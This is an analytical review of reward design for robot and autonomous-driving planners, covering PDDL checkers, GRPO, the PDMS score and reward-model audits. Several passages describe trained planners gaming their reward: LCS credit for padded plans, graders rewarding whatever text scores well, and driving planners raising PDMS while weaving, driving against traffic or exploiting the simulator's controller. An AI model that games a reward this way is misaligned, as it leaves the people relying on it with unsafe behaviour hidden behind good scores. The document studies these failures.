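When the worker tightens nut 2 first, the violation appears after four steps, and one step remains. Progress is (5 − 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.67, and the reward is −0.6 + 0.2 × 0.83 = −0.433.

This distance term lets GRPO learn even when all four plans fail in the same way. But GRPO's advantage does not depend on the size of a reward gap, so an unsafe plan that gets slightly closer to the goal than three tied unsafe plans has the same advantage as a safe plan would in its place. Training on such a group makes that unsafe plan more likely, and the ladder can favour a safe plan only once the planner writes one.

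Xu and colleagues left plan length out of the reward for successful plans because they wanted plans the checker would accept, not the shortest ones. A plan in which the worker walks back and forth several times before tightening the nuts in the right order still gets a reward of 1.

### What each stage of training added

The test set contained 200 prompts. A plan counted as a success only if the robot could execute it and it reached the goal and met the constraint.

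| Model | Success before training | After imitation | After GRPO | Precondition violations after imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 30.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 30.5% | 22.0% |

The models scored zero at first largely because they hadn't learned the required format or what the actions did, so much of the gain from imitation came from learning these. GRPO then added 9 to 12 percentage points in all three models, almost entirely by reducing precondition violations. The reward made the planners more competent, but this test shows little effect on safety because safety violations were already at or below 1 per cent after imitation. The checker didn't test the safety of plans that failed a precondition, so the true share of unsafe plans could be higher.

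In SLoSa, most of the safety came from the choice of training problems. When Qwen3-4B imitated plans made without constraints, 17.5 per cent of its test plans reached the goal, and 80 per cent of those broke a constraint. When it imitated plans for problems where the constraint ruled out the default plan, 59.5 per cent reached the goal, and 0.8 per cent of those, or one plan, broke a constraint. With a mixture in which half the constraints made no difference to the plan, 56 per cent reached the goal, and 5.4 per cent of those broke a constraint. The checker seems to have improved safety more by filtering examples than by supplying a reward.

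Two much larger commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 26.5 and 31 per cent of the prompts without special training. Their plans almost never broke a safety constraint, but most contained a step whose preconditions did not hold. The small models had trained on the same four domains, and all the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The comparison shows that training on a narrow task helps, but it does not show that a model with 4 billion parameters plans better in general.

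Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B separately for adapted versions of the VirtualHome and ALFWorld simulators. The planner received a full description of the scene and had to write the whole plan without feedback. Imitation again brought a large gain, and GRPO improved on it. Some of the constraints have little to do with household hazards. In one task the robot has to put a laptop on the table before a clock, and in another it has to open the fridge before picking up the salmon. These tasks test whether the planner can follow an unusual instruction about order, which is useful but only part of safety.

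In the physical test, a desktop arm stacked blocks. A vision-language model turned photographs of the starting and goal arrangements and a written safety rule into a PDDL3 problem. The checker returned rejected plans to the planner for revision, and the arm carried out only accepted plans. In 30 trials for each planner, the checker accepted 17 plans from the imitation-trained planner and 19 from the GRPO planner, and the arm completed 13 and 14 of them, respectively. The other accepted plans passed every symbolic check but failed because the arm placed a block inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. The difference of one completed run is too small to show whether GRPO helped.

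The checker is still useful after training because it can block any plan that breaks a listed rule. On the 200 test prompts, Llama-8B with up to three rounds of repair reached 77.5 per cent success after GRPO and 68 per cent after imitation alone. The GRPO version used about 1,780 tokens per problem, compared with 2,180 for the imitation-only version, because more of its first attempts passed.

### Whether an unsafe plan is worse than an impossible one

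In *SafeGen-LLM*, an earlier system from largely the same group, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same four domains but gave safety violations a lower reward than precondition violations. They reasoned that a safety violation breaks an explicit rule of the domain, whereas a failed precondition is a local mistake that may not be dangerous. SLoSa does the opposite because a plan with a failed precondition has no complete execution to judge.

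The choice of order matters when a planner finds no good plan. Under SLoSa's order, GRPO trains it to prefer unsafe plans that the robot could carry out over impossible ones. SafeGen-LLM's order reverses that preference. This seems better for a robot that acts without a second check, because an impossible step will often stop the machine.

Fan and colleagues measure progress within the two lower rungs as

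step at which the first violation occurs / length of a verified reference plan

The formula divides by the reference plan's length to prevent a simple form of reward hacking. If it divided by the length of the planner's own plan instead, a two-step plan that failed at its second step would get full credit for progress.

On 200 test problems, 50 per domain, average success rose from 72 per cent after imitation to 85.5 per cent after GRPO for Llama-8B, and from 87 to 95.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The number of problems with safety violations fell from 13 to 4 for Llama-8B and from 8 to 1 for Qwen3-14B. These drops are better evidence than SLoSa's results that a checker's reward can make plans safer, perhaps because imitation had left more violations to remove. The two studies used different problems and training details, so their results don't show which order of the ladder works better.

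The planners were tested on the same four domains they had trained on, although the paper describes these results as generalisation across domains. In a harder test, Qwen3-14B, which had trained only on PDDL, was given the same problems in ordinary language. Its average success fell from 95.5 to 84 per cent, and safety violations rose from 0.5 to 4 per cent. That is a fairly small loss for an unfamiliar format, but most people would use ordinary language to instruct a robot.

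*SafeGen-LLM* also gives a reason to be careful with SLoSa's comparison to commercial models. GPT-5.2 solved all 96 large Blocksworld and Grippers problems in a separate test, taking about 102 seconds each. The two search programs in the same test often ran out of time at 300 seconds.

### Rewards for the right steps in the right order

A simpler automatic reward compares the planner's steps with those of a reference plan. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboGPT-R1*, warn that a basic matching score encourages overlong plans, because every extra step is another chance to match something. Their alternative uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, even with other steps in between. The score is

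length of the LCS / length of the reference plan

Suppose the reference plan for the peach task is to open the fridge, wipe the plate, place the peach, and close the fridge. The table compares the LCS score with a basic reward based on the share of reference steps that appear anywhere in the plan.

| Plan | Basic matching | LCS |
|---|---|---|
| Open, place, close | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Close, place, place, wipe, wipe, open | 1 | 0.25 |
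| Wipe, open, place, close | 1 | 0.75 |
| Open, close, open, wipe, place, wipe, place, close | 1 | 1 |

Basic matching gives the second plan full marks although its steps are in a useless order. The LCS score corrects this, but it gives the third plan only 0.75 for wiping the plate before opening the fridge, even though that order is just as good as the reference order. A PDDL checker would accept both orders unless a rule forbade one.

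LCS does not penalise unnecessary steps. The last plan contains the four reference steps in order, so its four extra steps do not lower its score. A planner could repeat the full list of possible actions four times and match any four-step reference. Dividing the LCS length by the length of the longer plan would reduce the last plan's score to 0.5, but it would also penalise a sensible precaution missing from the reference, so a designer would need to choose the reference plans with care.

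Liu and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, using EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks. They kept the model, data and training budget the same and changed only the accuracy reward.

| Training | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.0% | 26% |
| GRPO, steps must match position by position | 43.7% | 20% |
| GRPO, reward used by REBP, an earlier planner | 48.3% | 34% |
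| GRPO, LCS | 55.3% | 50% |

REBP's reward measures how much of the plan is correct from the beginning, so it gives little credit to a planner that makes an early mistake and recovers. With position-by-position matching, one extra step at the start can put every later step out of place. The LCS score still credits the correct later steps in both cases, which probably explains its large advantage on long tasks. The reward improved success, but Liu and colleagues did not report plan lengths, so the experiment does not show whether it also made plans shorter.

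The planner did much worse in EB-Habitat, a benchmark it had not trained on, completing 22 per cent of tasks, though the original model completed only 14.7 per cent. In one failed EB-ALFRED task, it had to put two rolls of toilet paper on the back of a toilet. It placed the first and then kept trying to find and pick up toilet paper, apparently distracted by the roll it had already placed.

### Obeying a rule and finishing quickly

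Of the methods in this group, *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) deals most directly with both safety and efficiency, using a separate mechanism for each. In its tasks, a drone visits rooms or a robot arm moves blocks, under rules such as not entering the black room before the orange one. A plan is "safe" if it obeys these rules.

A language model first translates the person's command into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen next, eventually, always or until something else happens. It writes 20 paraphrases of the command and ten formulas for each paraphrase. A program then groups logically equivalent formulas and takes the translation from the largest group. This vote raised translation accuracy from 88.4 to 98 per cent for drone commands and from 87.4 to 95.2 per cent for the robot arm.

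The program then uses the winning formula to restrict what the planner can write, a technique called constrained decoding. Suppose the planner gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.04 to visiting landmarks A, B and D next, but the rules forbid visiting A before B. The program sets A's probability to zero and rescales those of B and D to 0.76 and 0.16. It also blocks any step that would make it impossible to finish the task within the rules.

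Constrained decoding doesn't make a plan fast, so Wu and colleagues searched for many plans that obeyed the rules, timed them in a simulator and trained the planner to imitate the fastest. They used these times to filter the training data and did no reinforcement learning. The table shows the effect of removing each part of the method, with times in simulator steps.

| Version | Drone: safe plans | Drone: time | Arm: safe plans | Arm: time |
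|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on fast plans | 77.8% | 968.0 | 81.4% | 878.5 |
| No constrained decoding | 80.8% | 541.0 | 69.6% | 816.9 |
| Both | 95.2% | 581.9 | 93.6% | 805.2 |

Training on fast plans improved both speed and safety. Constrained decoding made the drone's plans safer but about 8 per cent slower. Part of this slowdown may be an artefact of averaging times over safe plans only, since constrained decoding probably added safe plans for harder tasks. Even so, the results suggest that a system can enforce rules strictly and still learn to produce fast plans, without assigning a penalty to each violation.

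### A separate cost for each hazard

All the methods so far score written plans. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies safety costs to what a simulated robot does. The trained model is a vision-language-action model that produces low-level actions, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to a planner that writes sub-tasks.

The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in simulated homes. The checker covered five kinds of hazard:

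- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but that was now out of view
- damaging fragile things near the target
- knocking down an object in a precarious position, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation adds a cost of 1, separate from the reward for the task. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost within a limit. When a hazard develops over several steps, only the last step receives the cost. Zhang and colleagues leave a better way of dividing the cost among the steps to future work.

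They compared the result with FLaRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning mainly to improve task success. The table gives FLaRe's result first.

| Task | Success | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 86.5% | 12.4, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 92.8% | 7.1, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 63.7% | 43.4, 8.1 |

The total safety cost fell by 84 per cent, and success rose slightly on all three tasks. This is strong evidence that a robot can learn to avoid listed hazards without becoming less useful, at least in simulation. It does not show that a constraint works better than a fixed penalty, because FLaRe had no safety constraint. The remaining cost on the hardest task was 8.1, which is still far from zero.

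*VLSA* (2025) criticises the method for treating safety as a soft objective and putting no explicit limit on the robot's actions during deployment. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that adjustable penalties on average cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its system instead learns to estimate which states are still safe, pursues the task inside that region and switches to recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports 57 per cent less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

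### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A checker cannot penalise a hazard that its rules leave out, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints don't capture every real hazard. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a PDDL checker while a planner is still writing, and its guarantee similarly holds only for the task description given to the checker. It doesn't cover hazards missing from the description, mistakes in matching the description to the real scene, or failures of perception and movement.

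People can at least see this limit. Someone can read SafeVLA's five kinds of hazard and notice that none of them concerns spilled water. An engineer can then add a rule and run the new checker on every stored plan to find the ones that break it. A learned reward model has no such list, so engineers have to find its gaps by testing. ShieldVLA avoids hand-written costs by having a vision-language model score safety against a rubric. That may cover more hazards, but it again relies on a learned model, which has its own gaps.

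The reply is most convincing when people write the rules and the robot has a limited range of jobs. It is weaker when a model writes the rules for each new task, as in SELP and SLoSa's test on the robot arm. Even after voting, SELP mistranslated 2 per cent of drone commands and almost 5 per cent of arm commands. An engineer could spot a mistranslated rule, but would have to read it before the robot moves.

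## Experiments with rewards for driving decisions

Benchmarks for comparing driving planners often simulate a planned drive and return a score, which researchers can also use as a reward in training. Engineers can inspect the scoring rules, as they can with checkers for household tasks, but once a planner has trained on those rules, a higher score may no longer mean better driving.

### From a decision to a trajectory

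Some driving models, such as the one in *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), plan in two turns. The model receives images from three front-facing cameras, the intended route and the vehicle's recent motion. It first writes a meta-action with two parts, such as "accelerate" and "straight". It then writes the trajectory, with that decision in its context, as a list of coordinates, one for each of the next five seconds.

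A good decision can still lead to a bad trajectory. In one example from the paper, the light is green and the vehicle has been standing still. The model's decision is to accelerate, but its trajectory barely moves the vehicle. A reward for the decision alone would be at its maximum despite the bad trajectory, while a reward for the trajectory alone would be low and give no indication that the decision was right.

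Engineers can therefore reward the model for making the same decision as a human driver, for planning a good trajectory, and for planning a trajectory that carries out the decision. Simple rules are enough to check the first and third. Judging the quality of the trajectory is harder, and many researchers use PDMS for it.

### How PDMS scores a trajectory

PDMS comes from NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark built on recorded drives. A simulated vehicle follows the planned trajectory for four seconds, and a program then calculates

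PDMS = NC · DAC · (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the vehicle causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it causes a collision with another road user.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the vehicle stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP (ego progress) compares the vehicle's progress along the route with that of a reference planner, on a scale from 0 to 1.
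- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the vehicle always keeps more than a minimum time between itself and a possible collision, and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) all stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the scores of five trajectories that stay on the road and pass the comfort test.

| Trajectory | NC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
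|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but slow | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.833 |
| Safe and faster | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.958 |
| Fastest, but too close to another car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.583 |
| Stands still while the reference planner drives on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.583 |
| Causes a collision with another car | 0 | any | any | 0 |

NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so progress cannot make up for a collision or for leaving the road. Hitting a parked car only halves NC, but that still limits the score to 0.5, which ranks the trajectory below standing still.

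The gates protect the ranking of single trajectories, but a planner's benchmark score is an average over many scenes. Raising progress from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.125 to the score in every scene. A planner that achieved this by driving more aggressively could collide in 13 per cent of scenes and still match its old average. GRPO reduces this problem during training because it compares trajectories for the same scene, where one that collides ranks last. Comparisons of planners by average PDMS should still include collision counts.

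The score also ignores the margin by which a trajectory passes each test. A time to collision (TTC) just above the minimum gets the same score as a much longer one. PDMS has no term for the gap at the side of the vehicle, so squeezing past a cyclist can score as well as leaving plenty of room if both trajectories pass the collision and TTC tests. The theory of incomplete rewards deals with the risks of such omissions.

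### Four seconds of recorded traffic

In NAVSIM, the other road users replay their recorded movements, so a car does not brake or swerve when the simulated vehicle cuts in front of it. The simulation can therefore show a crash that a real driver would have avoided. It also cannot show the traffic jam that a hesitant vehicle would cause behind it.

Four seconds is also short. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle covers about 56 metres in that time, so a trajectory can score well even if it puts the vehicle in the wrong lane for a junction 100 metres ahead. In the original version of the benchmark, the planner produces one trajectory and receives no information about its consequences. Several papers, including *DriveMA*, nevertheless call PDMS a closed-loop metric, a term that usually means the planner receives new observations and plans again. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe PDMS more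 accurately in *S2Planner*, saying that it measures several aspects of plan quality but does not establish how a planner performs in interactive traffic.

Their planner reached a PDMS of 88.03 out of 100, but they used the test scenes to choose which saved version to report. They are also unusually open about how this can make small differences between published scores unreliable. They call the result exploratory and do not claim to have beaten a similar planner with nearly the same score.

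### When every trajectory scores zero

The gates can keep a planner from learning. If all the trajectories it samples for a difficult junction leave the road, each has a PDMS of 0, however far it strays. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from, as when the peach planner wrote four identical plans. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such scenes stopped its planner from improving. The planner had learned by imitation, mostly from ordinary traffic, so it kept failing in rare, dangerous situations however many trajectories it sampled.

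Their solution adds a teacher, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. When a trajectory scores below 0.8, the teacher compares it with the human driver's, writes a report on errors in the decision, reasoning, safety and efficiency, and suggests a correction. The planner tries again with this report in its prompt. If a new attempt scores higher than all the original ones, it joins the group of eight that GRPO compares, and training treats it as an answer to the original prompt without the report.

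SafeBranch similarly used hints and then deleted them. Luo and colleagues report higher scores than earlier vision-language-action models on NAVSIM. But the teacher knew what the human driver had done, so part of the benefit may have come from extra imitation in difficult scenes.

### Separate rewards in DriveMA

Zheng and colleagues wrote a program that labels human driving decisions from recorded trajectories. It labels a drive "stop" if the vehicle barely moves. Otherwise, it measures the trend in speed over five seconds. A gain of at least 0.429 metres per second squared counts as "accelerate", a loss of at least 0.448 as "decelerate", and anything in between as "keep". Ten other labels cover sideways movement, such as turning left or shifting slightly to the right. If the path could be either a turn or a lane change, a vision model classifies it from the camera images.

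These categories are broad. A car that slows steadily from 10 to 8 metres per second over five seconds counts as keeping its speed. Braking from 15 to 3 gets the same label as easing from 10 to 7. A trajectory can therefore match its meta-action even if the car brakes much too hard.

Training begins with imitation and continues with GRPO. The decision earns a reward for matching the human label. The trajectory's reward is

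driving score + 0.5 × agreement with the decision

To measure agreement, the program labels the model's own trajectory and compares that label with the decision the model wrote. In this comparison, a left turn and a left lane change both count as "left" because the program cannot always tell which one a path shows.

Ordinary GRPO would add the rewards and apply the total to every word of the answer. Suppose that, at the green light, one sample contains the correct decision to accelerate but a trajectory that stays still, earning 1 for the decision and 0.3 for the trajectory. Another contains the wrong decision, to keep the current speed, but a trajectory that drives off properly, earning 0 and 0.9. The first has the higher total, so ordinary GRPO would make its stationary trajectory more likely. DriveMA calculates a separate advantage for each turn, which makes the first sample's decision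 more likely and its trajectory less likely.

Even with the separation, rewarding the second trajectory teaches the model to drive off after deciding to keep its speed, because the two trajectories follow different decisions. The agreement reward counteracts this. A third sample that decided to accelerate and then did so would earn 0.9 for the trajectory and another 0.5 for agreement.

The main test used a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations. Its driving score was the Rater Feedback Score, which is based on experts' ratings of trajectories. The table gives results for the model with 2 billion parameters.

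| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Score on hardest cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.893 | 7.189 | 91.3% |
| GRPO with one combined reward | 7.978 | 7.087 | 96.0% |
| Separate turns: trajectory only | 8.009 | 7.146 | 88.5% |
| Separate turns: trajectory and agreement | 8.052 | 7.029 | 98.8% |
| Separate turns: trajectory and decision | 8.038 | 7.018 | 91.3% |
| Separate turns: all three | 8.060 | 7.251 | 98.8% |

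Rewarding only the trajectory improved the model's driving by the benchmark's measure but lowered the agreement between its stated decisions and its driving from 91.3 to 88.5 per cent. Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 98.8 per cent. Checking a vehicle's decision before it moves is useful only if the vehicle then carries out that decision. However, agreement does not make the decision right, since a model with perfect agreement can still decide to accelerate at a red light and then do so.

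The effect on driving quality is less certain. Most of the gain over imitation came from the trajectory reward, and the agreement reward added only 0.043 to the overall score. On the hardest cases, adding either of the other two rewards alone lowered the score but adding both raised it, which looks like chance variation. The Rater Feedback Score was also used both as the training reward and as the test measure. It is somewhat reassuring that the model also improved on a separate measure, its average distance from the human driver's path, which fell from 2.77 metres after imitation to 2.62 with all three rewards.

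Reward training on only 479 expert-scored trajectories raised the overall score from 7.804 to 8.005 without an extra stage of training on driving questions. Because expert ratings are expensive, this may be the experiment's most useful practical result.

Two papers called *DriveMA* have the same authors, models and main results. They describe one set of experiments, so the second does not replicate the first. The later paper focuses on checking trajectories against decisions. In the earlier one, Zheng and colleagues ask whether a short meta-action works better than written reasoning. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the predicted position after five seconds was wrong by an average of 3.62 metres with a meta-action, 3.88 with structured reasoning and 4.02 with neither. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference between a meta-action and structured reasoning almost disappeared. The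 larger model did better when given correct reasoning than when given a correct meta-action. Reasoning therefore contains more useful information, but a small model often gets it wrong.

### Other models as judges

If a driving model writes out its reasoning, another model can grade that reasoning to produce a reward, as in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025). A grader can give credit for noticing a pedestrian behind a parked van, which no rule about trajectories would do directly. But the grade is a plan-level reward, so it doesn't measure whether the vehicle then slows down. Training can also teach the planner to write whatever the grader scores highly.

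*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models to reward the driving itself. It trained a small network to steer and accelerate in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network does not write plans, so the experiment tests an execution-level reward, not a language planner.

CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence, compares a view from above with "The road is clear with no car accidents" and with a sentence about two cars colliding. When a detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcycle or an animal, Qwen3-VL also describes the danger from several recent camera images, and CLIP compares the latest image with that description. The combined safety score sets a target speed. With a maximum of 30 kilometres per hour, a score of 0.2 would give a target of 6. To calculate the reward, the system then multiplies scores for matching the target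 speed, staying in the lane, pointing along the road and driving steadily, and subtracts a large penalty for a crash.

The language model is too slow to control a vehicle, so the system uses it only in training. The finished network drives without it.

In 30 test drives, ten routes for each of three training runs, the network reached its destination 57 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for VLM-RL, an earlier method that used only fixed sentences. Its average impact speed was 1.75 kilometres per hour, compared with 10.09 for VLM-RL. However, the new network collided in about six drives and VLM-RL in about three, so the evidence suggests that its collisions were gentler but not less frequent. The published average and standard deviation imply that the impact speed was about 5 kilometres per hour in one training run and close to zero in the other two, so another run could change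 the average considerably.

The advantage was clearer in dense traffic, where the new network collided in 30 per cent of drives and VLM-RL in 50 per cent. In four unfamiliar towns, the new network collided at lower speeds than the other methods but reached its destination in only 6 per cent of drives. A network trained with a hand-written reward for smooth driving did so in 14 per cent.

Four other methods that used vision-language judges failed in a different way. Their vehicles averaged less than 0.4 kilometres per hour in the tests and never reached a destination, though one method had no collisions. When a reward mostly recognises danger, a vehicle can learn that staying put is safest, much as false alarms made doing nothing the best plan in the peach example.

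### The same planners before and after reward training

The most direct test of PDMS as a training target is *When the Score Becomes the Target*, by Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026). They took published planners with two versions, one trained by imitation and one trained further with rewards, and measured behaviour that PDMS does not score. For ReCogDrive and NoRD, the reward was PDMS itself. For Qwen-Drive, it was PDMS with slightly different weights, plus an extra reward for staying close to the human driver's path.

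The table lists the version before reward training first. Direction is a score for not driving against oncoming traffic. Lane keeping is the share of scenes in which the vehicle did not stray more than half a metre from the lane's centre line for two seconds. Jitter measures how much the planned path wiggles.

| Planner | PDMS | Direction | Lane keeping | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863, 0.905 | 0.980, 0.967 | 86.0%, 80.2% | 0.50, 1.69 |
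| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869, 0.903 | 0.980, 0.974 | 85.7%, 83.2% | 0.64, 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879, 0.905 | 0.987, 0.985 | 86.3%, 85.1% | 0.48, 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738, 0.846 | 0.946, 0.963 | 81.3%, 82.7% | 0.99, 0.78 |

PDMS rose for all four planners. Both ReCogDrive planners got worse on every other measure in the table, and the smaller one's planned paths wiggled more than three times as much. Qwen-Drive changed less, and its small drop on the direction measure could be due to chance. NoRD improved on every measure, perhaps because it started from a much lower level. Training on an incomplete score therefore doesn't always damage the qualities the score omits, but nothing in the score prevents such damage.

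To confirm that PDMS is insensitive to direction, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories with the same speed profile and nearly equal progress. One trajectory in each pair followed the route, and the other shifted into an oncoming lane. The wrong-way trajectories travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS was 0.00002. If direction had been a gate like NC, the same trajectories would have scored 0.797 lower.

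Selecting trajectories by predicted score exposed the same gap without any training. TOAD searches for trajectories with a high predicted PDMS. After one round of search, taking the top-scoring candidate raised the actual PDMS by 0.008 but lowered the direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. The direction score did not drop this way when TOAD used a later version of PDMS that includes direction.

The comfort term had little effect because only 410 of 291,504 evaluations failed it. One of its six tests could never fail, because the simulated vehicle's sideways acceleration was always zero. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of another planner's 800 candidate trajectories tied for the highest PDMS, although some of these wiggled far more than others.

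NoRD's average progress rose after reward training, even though its planned speed fell. The average rose because more trajectories passed the gates, which set progress to zero for any trajectory that fails. Among the trajectories that passed, progress hardly changed. Safety therefore improved, but part of that improvement would appear as efficiency in the published breakdown.

### What the controller hides

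NAVSIM computes PDMS from the motion of a simple vehicle model that a simulated controller steers along the planned trajectory, not from the trajectory itself. The controller smooths out abrupt changes in the plan. With reward training, ReCogDrive-2B's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the peak in the simulated motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the planned positions of DiffusionDriveV2, another planner trained with rewards, they removed at least 70 per cent of the jitter, but average PDMS changed by less than 0.01. Training a planner on PDMS therefore does almost nothing to discourage jerky plans.

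This would be harmless if every vehicle had the same controller. To test the effect of changing the controller, the researchers ran planners in a simulator that provides new images every half second, so each planner could replan as the scene changed. One version of the simulator used the NAVSIM controller, and the other moved the vehicle exactly as planned. The table gives PDMS on the same 288 scenes before and after reward training or, for TOAD, without and with its search.

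| Planner | With the controller | Moved exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580, 0.798 | 0.688, 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628, 0.786 | 0.690, 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697, 0.834 | 0.787, 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462, 0.648 | 0.516, 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843, 0.916 | 0.761, 0.854 |

Reward training improved the first three planners when they ran with the controller and made them much worse when they ran without it. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before reward training and 27 after. Without the controller, the number rose from 26 to 111.

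Qwen-Drive's plans show how this can happen. A vehicle driving at 5 metres per second might plan to reach 7 in half a second and then slow to 6. The simulator carries out only the first half second of the plan, so the vehicle reaches 7. The next plan is then to reach 9 and slow to 8. Each plan includes a slowdown, but the next plan replaces it before the vehicle slows down.

After reward training, 83 per cent of Qwen-Drive's plans predicted such a slowdown. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had predicted for the same moment. In one scene the vehicle went from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. When the researchers stopped the planner from replanning, removing the controller made almost no difference to the planner's score. NAVSIM tests single plans, so it would have missed the problem.

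These results do not predict how the planners would behave on a road. No real vehicle follows a plan exactly, and the 288 scenes came from situations in which another planner had failed. The other road users also only repeated their recorded movements, though an earlier test with traffic that reacted produced similar losses. The researchers did not establish which feature of the plans caused the reversal. NoRD, which kept its gain, can choose only from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving. This restriction may explain why it kept the gain, but nobody has tested this by removing the restriction.

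The experiment shows that a gain in PDMS depends on the controller as well as the planner. An engineer who moves a planner to a vehicle with a different controller needs to test it again, with repeated planning, before relying on the gain.

More of these trade-offs appear with the broader score in the second version of NAVSIM, which adds a gate for direction and terms for lane keeping and for consistency between successive plans. The full test also starts the vehicle from altered positions. On the original scenes, ReCogDrive-2B's score for consistent, comfortable motion fell from 0.764 to 0.329 after reward training. The overall scores of both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive showed no clear change, while NoRD's rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

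Reward training can also improve driving over periods longer than four seconds. Plan-R1, a planner tested in 15-second scenarios, replans ten times a second. In tests where other traffic reacted to Plan-R1, reward training raised its overall score from 0.810 to 0.877 and the share of scenarios in which it stayed on the road from 94.8 to 98.1 per cent. Its peak jerk along the road rose by about a quarter but mostly stayed within the comfort limits. The training had no clear effect on the score for avoiding at-fault collisions.

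## Audits of reward models against human judgement

Unlike PDMS, a learned reward model has no formula to read, so researchers audit it by comparing its scores with people's judgements of how well recorded robot runs went. The audits below all test execution-level rewards.

### How RoboReward and Robometer learn to score

RoboReward and Robometer are open reward models from 2026, both fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL. They take an instruction and a video as input.

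The reward model in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores a finished run from 1 to 5 in whole numbers. A score of 1 means the run changed nothing that serves the goal, 3 means it made good progress but broke a major requirement, 4 means it missed a single minor requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement.

Most of their videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations in which the robot succeeds. They turned some of these successes into failures by cutting the video off before the robot had finished or by changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. Real failures came from RoboArena's human-scored runs. The final training set had 45,072 examples.

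Robometer gives more detailed output. For every frame it returns progress from 0 to 1 and an estimate of whether the task is complete, and when it receives two videos it also predicts which run was better. In a successful demonstration, the training target for progress is

frame number / total number of frames

so a frame halfway through the video counts as half the task. This rule makes little sense for a failed run, in which the robot might drop the peach halfway and never pick it up. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, therefore used unscored failures only in comparisons, where the label just has to show that the successful run was better. They also played parts of successful videos backwards, with targets that fell as the robot undid its work. Their training data covered more than a million runs on 21 kinds of robot.

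Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward, a version of Qwen3-VL with extra training, on 2,831 examples whose scores people had checked. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was wrong by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.89 for Qwen3-VL without the extra training. But most of the test examples came from the same procedure as the training examples. On the 1,000 runs from RoboArena, which include natural failures, the extra training reduced the error only from 0.85 to 0.77.

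An experiment with the smaller version supports the same conclusion. Without the manufactured failures, its average error on the whole test rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but on RoboArena it stayed at about 0.80. Lee and colleagues conclude that manufactured failures help a model generalise, since they cover many more robots than RoboArena does. That may be right, but the test doesn't show that manufactured failures help with natural failures on those other robots.

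### Human rankings of real runs

Tian and colleagues used only natural failures. They tested three other reward models on 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six runs by different robot policies from similar starting positions. GVL uses a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the frames of a video in shuffled order. ReWiND is a network trained on successful runs and altered copies of them. Dopamine is a fine-tuned vision-language model that also receives a picture of the goal.

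For each run, Tian and colleagues added up the model's scores over time. They then took every pair of runs that the human evaluator had scored differently and checked whether the model ranked them in the same order. Random guessing would match the evaluator's order half the time.

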